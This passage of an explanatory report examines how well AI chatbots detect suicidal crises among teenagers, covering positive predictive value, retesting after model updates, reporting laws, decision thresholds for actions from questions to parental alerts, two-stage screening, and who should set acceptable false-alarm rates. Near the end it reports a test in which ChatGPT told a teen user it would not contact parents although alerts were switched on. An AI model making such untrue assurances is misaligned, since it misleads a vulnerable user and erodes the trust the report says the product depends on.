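The best independent figures come from Lawrence, Kansas. The Associated Press obtained the school district's records and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The PPV was therefore a little over one-third.

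That figure covers every kind of incident, so the PPV for self-harm alone could be higher or lower. School officials' judgments also served as the reference standard, and the officials may have dismissed some writing that a clinician would have asked about. A PPV of one-third is still much higher than the 12.5% in the million-user example, perhaps because Gaggle's staff review material before alerting a school.

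The Lawrence records contain only incidents that Gaggle flagged, so they can't show how many students in danger it missed. In 2023, Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND studied this kind of software and found little evidence of how accurately it detects suicide risk or whether it helps students. Years of use in schools have produced many anecdotes about lives saved and false alarms, but these can't establish the software's sensitivity.

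### When a result expires

A measured sensitivity applies to one combination of model, instructions, classifier and threshold, and to the language teenagers were using at the time. Any of these can change within weeks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares ChatGPT's default model of August 15, 2025, with the version that replaced it on October 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mental health score rose from 0.27 to 0.93, and the score for conversations about self-harm intent rose from 0.87 to 0.93.

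The scores measure how often a grading model found nothing in the reply that OpenAI prohibits, so they don't measure detection directly. OpenAI created the mental health test for that update, and it tends to build such tests around cases that existing models handle badly. The older model was therefore likely to score low, and the improvement in ordinary use was probably smaller than the gain in scores. Even so, a test of the August model would have been out of date seven weeks later.

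OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, midway through the second round of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, although the test accounts may have used a different model. Within eleven weeks, the company had published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). An outside test that takes three months can therefore be partly out of date by the time it is published.

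A company should retest whenever it changes the model, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the classifier, the threshold, the age predictor or the rules for alerts. Even small changes to instructions could move a model's score by several points in either direction in the K-Bench tests. The company also needs to test at regular intervals because new slang can appear at any time.

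The number of flags is not a reliable way to detect a problem. In the million-user example, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% would reduce weekly flags from 11,410 to 11,260. Most flags are false alarms, so chance alone often causes a difference of that size between two weeks.

A fixed set of test conversations would show much more clearly whether an update made detection worse. With 200 crisis conversations, the same fall would raise the number of misses from about 10 to about 30. But the slang in a fixed set becomes dated, so testers also need a fresh set and should report the two results separately.

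Changes in the audit can also make results hard to compare. In the Ash study, psychologists confirmed 45 cases that the classifier had missed in September and 35 in December. The researchers had tightened the rule for sending conversations to the psychologists by December, so the drop may not mean that the classifier improved.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. How far this includes general assistants such as ChatGPT is debatable. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service, and publish its details.

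From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it does not require them to report sensitivity, specificity or separate figures for minors.

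The number of referrals would show very little about how many crises the chatbot missed. If every flag in the million-user example led to a referral, the company would issue 11,410 a week. A detector that found only half of the crises, with the same false-alarm rate, would issue about 10,735. The regulator could not tell from this 6% drop whether the chatbot had missed crises or had fewer users in distress. A company could also raise its count by lowering the threshold and referring more people who don't need a referral.

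SB 243 lets people sue if a violation injures them, and a lawsuit can reveal individual crises that a chatbot missed, usually after serious harm. But researchers can't calculate a miss rate from a few known misses without knowing the total number of crises.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It does not require companies to publish how well the protocol works.

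The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring accuracy figures. Online services that moderate content automatically must publish indicators of how accurate their systems are and how often they may be wrong. It is unclear how far this applies to private conversations with a chatbot, and a company could calculate an error rate from flagged content alone, which would leave out the crises its system missed. To reveal those, a law would have to require companies to review a random sample of unflagged conversations and report how many they read and how many crises they found.

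## What miss and false-alarm rates are acceptable

The acceptable rates depend on what a company does when its system flags a teenager. Answering an unnecessary question takes the teenager a few seconds, but a police visit that wasn't needed can be dangerous. The same detector can therefore be accurate enough to prompt a question but far too inaccurate to justify calling an ambulance.

### Why a miss seems worse than a false alarm

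Most people would rather have a chatbot raise a false alarm than miss a crisis, because a death is irreversible, unlike an awkward question. This argument is broadly sound, but it depends on four premises, some much weaker than others.

Accepting more false alarms in order to reduce misses assumes that a miss does permanent harm while a company can correct a false alarm. This is usually true, but a false alarm can also do lasting damage, for example if a parent reacts violently, or if a teenager decides never to confide in anyone again and later has a real crisis.

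It also assumes that missed crises lead to deaths, but only a few do. About 9 in every 100,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 die by suicide in a year, and about 14% of high school students seriously consider it. Even if every death came from that 14%, fewer than one in 1,500 of those students would die that year. Attempts and months of untreated misery are far more common, so a missed crisis can be serious even when nobody dies.

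The weakest premise is that detecting a crisis makes harm less likely. Zuromski and colleagues note that dialectical behavior therapy has reduced suicidal thoughts in young people, but that the evidence for most other psychosocial treatments is weak or insufficient. Treatment also can't work unless the flag leads to the teenager receiving it.

The last premise is that false alarms cost little, which is plausible for a question and implausible for a police visit.

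Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the teenagers a detector correctly flags would otherwise attempt suicide, and that acting on the flag prevents one in ten of those attempts. The company then has to find 200 teenagers in crisis to prevent one attempt. If preventing an attempt is worth asking 20,000 needless questions, finding one teenager in crisis is worth asking 100. That still favors catching crises over avoiding false alarms, but by much less than directly comparing a death with a question would suggest.

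### What false alarms cost

An alert can expose a teenager to a dangerous parent. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of parental alerts, one fictional teenager, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that he would hurt her if it contacted him. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure, as it did for the other personas, but sending one might have been the worse error. Nobody knows how often this situation arises, and Zuromski and colleagues point out that researchers have not established how a chatbot could recognize it.

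She was in crisis, so her case isn't a false alarm in the usual sense. This kind of harm reduces the benefit of a correct alert, and making the detector more accurate would not remove it.

Police visits carry a similar risk. Crisis hotlines sometimes call the police when they judge that danger is imminent. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that such interventions can go badly, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. These accounts come from consultations, so they can show that the harm occurs but not how often.

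Alerting parents may also lead teenagers to stop disclosing. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of parental notification among the reasons suicidal young people don't seek help, and cite research on adults suggesting that such barriers lead some people to use chatbots instead. No study seems to have measured how many teenagers stop disclosing once they learn about alerts. If many do, the effect could outweigh a large gain in accuracy. Suppose 1,500 teenagers in crisis would write to a chatbot, but a third of them stop because it alerts parents readily. A detector with 95% sensitivity would find 950 of the remaining 1,000. A system with only 70% sensitivity that alerted parents less readily and deterred nobody would find 1,050 of the 1,500. The first system would still score higher in the company's tests, because they include only the teenagers who write.

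The institute worries that needless referrals teach teenagers to ignore the ones that matter. This is plausible but untested. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults in which some people found a referral distressing even though they were in crisis.

Staff face the same problem. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) warn of "alarm fatigue" among clinicians when most alerts are wrong. School officials in Kansas dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts they received. The detector in the million-user example flags 11,410 teenagers a week. If each review takes ten minutes, the company needs about 48 full-time reviewers for every million teenage users. With fewer reviewers, reviews become rushed or urgent cases wait.

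### From costs to a threshold

A company can turn these judgments into a rule. Let B be the good it does by acting on a teenager who is in crisis, and C the harm it does by acting on one who isn't. If the probability of a crisis is p, acting does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

The two sides are equal at the threshold probability, which is

threshold = C / (B + C).

If finding one crisis is worth 99 false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (99 + 1), or 1%. If it is worth four, the threshold is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives a medical example. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

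Vickers and Elkin used this threshold to score whole tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, subtracts the false positives from the true positives after converting them into the same unit:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold),

where n is the number of people tested. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine importer who subtracts costs in euros from income in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate, and so does anyone who wants to subtract false alarms from found cases.

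The detector in the million-user example finds 1,425 crises and raises 9,985 false alarms. The table gives its net benefit per million teenagers at several exchange rates, along with that of flagging everyone. (Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero.)

| False alarms that one found case is worth | Threshold probability | Net benefit of the detector | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
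| 999 | 0.1% | +1,415 | +501 |
| 99 | 1% | +1,324 | −8,586 |
| 19 | 5% | +899 | −51,053 |
| 4 | 20% | −1,071 | −248,125 |

A net benefit of +1,324 is equivalent to finding 1,324 teenagers in crisis with no false alarms. A net benefit of −1,071 means the company would do better to switch the detector off. Net benefit is zero when finding one case is worth about seven false alarms, because the detector raises about seven false alarms for every crisis it finds.

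Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the PPV is above the threshold probability for that action. The detector's PPV of 12.5% is well above the 1% threshold for asking a gentle question, where an exchange rate of 99 seems reasonable. But it is well below the 20% threshold for calling a teenager's parents, which applies if finding one crisis is worth only four unfounded calls.

### A ladder of actions

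A company can choose among several actions, from asking a question in the chat to calling emergency services. The exchange rates below are invented, and readers may well prefer others. The last column applies to the million-user example, with a base rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 95%.

| Action | False alarms that one found case is worth | Lowest acceptable PPV | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
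|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the teenager is safe | 99 | 1% | 14% |
| Offer a hotline | 49 | 2% | 7% |
| Have a person review the chat | 19 | 5% | 2.7% |
| Alert a parent | 4 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Call the emergency services | 1 | 50% | 0.14% |

An action stops being worthwhile at these rates, so a company should aim for much lower rates. The example detector's 1% false-alarm rate is low enough for the first three actions but not for the last two.

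Asking is the least burdensome action, and trials have found no extra short-term distress from it. But those trials didn't test repeated questioning by a chatbot. At a weekly false-alarm rate of 14%, a teenager who is fine would get the question about every seven weeks on average, and some would get it far more often. Each repetition probably makes the next more annoying and less likely to get an honest answer, so the acceptable false-alarm rate for frequent users is lower than the table suggests.

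An unneeded hotline offer also does little harm, although it interrupts the conversation and can feel like a dismissal. Its benefit is uncertain because few people may call. Some products now let users contact a hotline from within the chat. Zuromski and colleagues propose a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the teenager directly to a human counselor. If that led more teenagers to get help, each correct flag would do more good, and the company could accept more false alarms per crisis found. But each false alarm would also do more harm, because it would take up counselors' time.

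Human review intrudes somewhat on the teenager's privacy, even if the reviewer decides to do nothing. Alerts to parents and emergency calls are much more intrusive, and they also need a narrower target condition. A teenager who often wishes to be dead counts as a true case if the response is to ask a question, but not if it is to call an ambulance, which requires signs of imminent danger.

A company can't choose an acceptable miss rate separately from the false-alarm rate, because moving the threshold changes both. Suppose a stricter setting of the same detector raises specificity from 99% to 99.9% but lowers sensitivity from 95% to 70%. The detector would then miss 450 of the 1,500 crises instead of 75, but raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 9,985.

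| Setting | Crises missed | PPV | Net benefit for a question (1 to 99) | Net benefit for a parental alert (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 75 | 12.5% | +1,324 | −1,071 |
| Strict | 450 | 51% | +1,040 | +800 |

The sensitive setting is better for deciding when to ask a teenager a question, and the strict one for deciding when to alert a parent. A 30% miss rate is defensible for parental alerts if the chatbot still asks the teenagers those alerts miss about their safety and offers them a hotline. It would be hard to defend if the alert were the chatbot's only response.

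To use several thresholds at once, a company needs a detector with calibrated scores, which means that if it gives each conversation in a group a 20% probability of being a crisis, about 20% of them should be crises. Seyedsalehi and Fazel complain that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration.

### Two-stage screening

When a screening test has a low PPV, clinicians usually follow a positive result with a second, more careful test, which also makes more drastic actions easier to justify. Men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer can have a second test before anyone decides on a biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. Similarly, when a patient screens positive on the ASQ suicide screener, a trained clinician asks about plans, past behavior and support at home before deciding whether the patient needs a full psychiatric evaluation.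 Hospitals can therefore tolerate the ASQ's false alarms, because a positive screen leads first to this brief safety assessment, not directly to psychiatric admission.

A chatbot's own question can serve as the second stage. Suppose it asks all 11,410 flagged teenagers whether they are thinking about suicide. Of those in crisis, 60% say yes, and 3% of the others give an answer that looks like a yes. (These figures are invented.)

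| Answer | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 855 | 300 | 74% |
| No | 570 | 9,685 | 5.6% |

If a teenager answers yes, the probability of a crisis rises from 12.5% to 74%, high enough to justify alerting a parent under the exchange rates above. If the answer is no, the probability falls to 5.6%, still high enough to justify offering a hotline. The chatbot shouldn't conclude from a no that a teenager is safe, since 570 of the teenagers who said no were in crisis.

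Human reviewers could do the same job. If they were as accurate as the second review assumed earlier, 1,282 true cases and 499 false alarms would remain. At an exchange rate of four, the net benefit would rise from −1,071 to about +1,157, even though the reviewers would miss some real crises.

The comparison with a hospital is limited because a patient who screens positive is already in the building with the people who will assess them, while a teenager can close the chat before answering. A second stage also takes time, so when someone says they are about to act, the company should not make an urgent response wait for a reviewer. The fall in follow-up questions after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens is worrying because those questions are the easiest second test for the product to give.

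### The 95% standard

The best-known numerical standard for chatbots comes from Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, which describes the methods of the Youth AI Safety Institute and requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. Common Sense Media does not demand perfection, since humans make mistakes too, but argues that when a miss can be fatal, "vigilance rather than precision is the appropriate standard". It sets its thresholds with clinical guidance and expert input and may revise them as evidence develops, but it does not publish a calculation for the 95% figure.

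OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users are in crisis each week, so a 5% miss rate would mean missing about 60,000 of them. Common Sense Media takes into account that a failure rate tolerable in a niche product can harm a great many children in a popular one.

Small tests also can't reliably show whether a product meets the standard. If a tester uses 40 prompts and allows two misses, a chatbot with a true sensitivity of only 90% has a 22% chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true sensitivity is above 95%, a tester would need 59 independent disclosures with no misses.

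It is also unclear which messages the 95% standard covers. The methods page refers to "clear" disclosures, but the institute applied the standard to every prompt on its most serious topics that psychiatrists thought warranted a resource. A message can warrant a resource without being a clear disclosure. A chatbot that misses 12% of these prompts might be missing only the ambiguous ones, so it would be useful to report results for clear and ambiguous prompts separately.

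The largest omission is specificity, since Common Sense Media sets no maximum false-alarm rate. A chatbot could meet the 95% standard by adding a hotline number to every reply. The institute does recommend that OpenAI reduce needless referrals for less serious conditions such as ADHD, but a developer could ignore this advice and still pass the 95% test.

A referral places only a small burden on a teenager, which justifies a low threshold but not an unlimited number of false alarms. Even if finding one crisis is worth 99 needless referrals, a chatbot in the million-user example does more harm than good if it flags more than about 14% of the teenagers who are not in crisis each week. If the burden were close to zero, the best design would be a permanent hotline button that everyone could see, which requires no detector, but a referral that appears only when something is wrong is useful partly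 because it is unusual.

The 95% standard therefore seems reasonable as a minimum for questions and referrals, as long as testers also limit false alarms on ordinary conversations and hard negatives. It would be a poor standard for parental alerts, because pursuing 95% sensitivity could flood families with false alarms.

### OpenAI's policy on alerts

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach to parental alerts, which it sends only in "limited high-risk situations" and, for self-harm, after human review. This is compatible with the 95% standard because a referral in the chat and an email to a parent have different consequences. A company could sensibly offer help to almost everyone who might need it and alert parents only in a small number of serious cases.

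But OpenAI has not said how probable or how severe a crisis must be before it alerts a parent. Any such policy implies a judgment about how bad an unfounded alert is compared with a missed crisis, whether or not the company has considered it. Requiring 80% certainty, for instance, would imply that an unfounded alert is four times as bad. Parents who link their accounts to a child's might not realize they had accepted that ratio.

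A cautious threshold also can't easily explain the institute's results. Its testers wrote explicit disclosures, and one persona repeatedly asked for a plan to end her life. Any reasonable estimate would put the probability of a crisis in that conversation far above 20%. Either the accounts could not yet send alerts, as OpenAI suggests, or the system failed to recognize the severity, or OpenAI applies another condition that it hasn't published. The institute asks the company to publish what triggers an alert and how long one should take.

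OpenAI also needs to be honest with teenagers. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked and notifications were on. Such a promise might encourage a teenager to disclose more at first, but if an alert followed, they would have good reason not to trust the chatbot again.

### How accurate is accurate enough to pay for itself?

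*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimates how accurate suicide prediction must be to be worth the money. It uses a simulated population of American adults with a family doctor. The doctor evaluates everyone a prediction method flags, at a cost of $76 each, and then offers one of two treatments. Safety planning with follow-up phone calls costs another $96 and reduces suicide attempts by 17%, while cognitive behavioral therapy costs $1,088 and reduces them by 53%.

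The researchers counted a program as cost-effective if it gained a year of life in good health for $150,000 or less. The table shows what a method with 95% specificity would need to achieve.

| | Phone calls | Cognitive behavioral therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 17% (7–37%) | 36% (23–60%) |
| PPV for a suicide attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV for a death by suicide | 0.07% | 0.15% |

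A PPV of 0.8% means about 124 false alarms for every correct prediction, but Ross and colleagues point out that doctors accept similar odds elsewhere. American guidelines recommend blood thinners for patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. Several suicide models already exceed the required accuracy, with PPVs for attempts of 2% to 6%.

This is a strong argument against rejecting a detector merely because most of its flags are wrong. The required accuracy also depends on the action that follows a flag. The therapy prevents more attempts per patient, but it costs so much more that it needs a PPV about twice as high as the other treatment does. If either treatment worked only half as well as the trials suggest, its required PPV would double.

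The figures don't transfer directly to chatbots because they concern future suicide attempts by adults, while a chatbot detects a teenager's present state. For the detector in the million-user example to meet the 0.8% requirement, about 6% of the teenagers it correctly flagged would have to be people who would otherwise attempt suicide within a year. That is possible, since about 6% of the young emergency patients in the CASSY study attempted suicide within three months, but nobody has measured this rate among chatbot users.

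The model also leaves out some of the harms that matter most here, including stigma, frightened parents and teenagers who stop talking, although it does include the cost of an unnecessary appointment. Most of the evidence that the treatments work comes from people who had sought emergency care, often after a suicide attempt. Ross and colleagues consider this a serious limitation and recommend pilot studies rather than wide adoption.

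### The British advice against risk tools

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, takes a far more negative view of risk tools. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, it tells clinicians not to use them to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*. Clinicians should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

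In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this advice to mental health services generally. It states that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and calls continuing to sort patients into risk levels "unacceptable". Of the people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, 80% were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. In the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025), Jeya Balakrishna, who contributed to the guidance, calls tick-box assessments ineffective and outdated.

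The 80% figure shows that a low rating does not guarantee safety, but the ratings could still be informative. If clinicians had rated 98% of all patients as low or no risk, for example, the other 2% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their death rate would be about twelve times as high as everyone else's. To judge the ratings, we would need to know how many of the patients who survived were also rated low.

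In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) describe a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk suicide predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They report similar results from all later prospective studies, and argue that services should give every patient an adequate standard of care instead of choosing whom to help by predicted risk.

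Pokorny's PPV of 3.7% means 26 false alarms for each suicide predicted. That would be far too many if each alarm led to compulsory hospitalization, but quite acceptable if it led to a phone call. The deaths in the low-risk group are a more serious problem, because a service that offers help only to high-risk patients offers none to most of the people who will die.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticize how NICE reached its advice. The committee's review included only two studies, which compared risk assessments by different kinds of staff, and neither compared using a tool with not using one. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) acknowledges that these studies did not meet its inclusion criteria and that the committee relied mostly on experience. The committee also declined to recommend further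 research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

The committee's main fear was that services would use a low score to deny someone care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that this is a serious concern, but note that clinicians without tools can deny care too, and that nobody has shown whether this happens more often with tools or without them. They prefer the 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which supports screening with validated tools but treats the effects of prediction models as unknown. Fazel helped develop some of the prediction tools, but neither researcher wants services to adopt such tools before trials have tested whether patients benefit.

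Their criticism of the evidence is persuasive, but it shows only that NICE was too certain, not that the tools work. The disagreement matters less for chatbots, because both sides are mainly arguing about predicting what a patient will do, not about responding to what a teenager has just written. The fear about denied care still applies, though. A company should use a flag to add help and never withhold help because there is no flag. A teenager who asks for a hotline number should get it whatever the classifier's score.

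### Who should set the ratio

How many false alarms to accept for each crisis detected is a value judgment that no calculation can settle. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI gives people an opportunity to state such values openly instead of leaving them unstated or letting professionals alone decide them. Chatbot companies currently set this ratio whenever they choose a detection threshold, and they don't publish the ratio.

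Companies are poorly placed to set these rates alone. They pay for reviewers, which gives them a reason to flag too few teenagers. They also face lawsuits over deaths, which could lead them to send alerts that protect the company more than the child. Neither incentive reflects the harm a needless alert does to a family.

Clinicians know more about what happens after a referral, but they also differ on how to balance misses against false alarms. Vickers and colleagues describe some doctors who worry mostly about missing a disease and others who worry mostly about unnecessary procedures. The right balance can also depend on the patient. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a clinician might set a higher threshold for hospital admission when someone has strong support at home. A chatbot company rarely knows whether a teenager has that support.

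Parents have a strong claim to a say in alerts because they are responsible for their children and often have to act. But the parents who volunteer their opinions are unlikely to include those whose children are most afraid of being found out.

Teenagers bear the consequences of both misses and false alarms, but adults have mostly left them out of the discussion. Zuromski and colleagues want young people who have had suicidal thoughts to help define a good response, partly because replies that adults approve of might discourage teenagers from seeking help. They don't think companies should defer to young people entirely, especially when danger is imminent. A teenager in crisis may want secrecy above all, so it makes sense to ask teenagers about the policy when they are well.

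Evaluators could ask each group how many false alarms it would accept to find one real crisis, and check whether the answers lead to different decisions. Suppose most teenagers say between 2 and 10, and most parents say between 20 and 100. The detector in the million-user example raises seven false alarms per crisis, so most parents would approve of acting on its flags, but many teenagers would not. Human review lowers the rate to about 0.4 false alarms per crisis, which most people in both groups would accept. A more accurate second stage could therefore resolve much of the disagreement even if neither group changed its values.

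For cases like the 14-year-old with the abusive father, a company could let teenagers name another trusted adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counselor, to receive the alert instead. Some parents would object, and some teenagers would name a friend who could not help, so the company would need rules about who qualifies.
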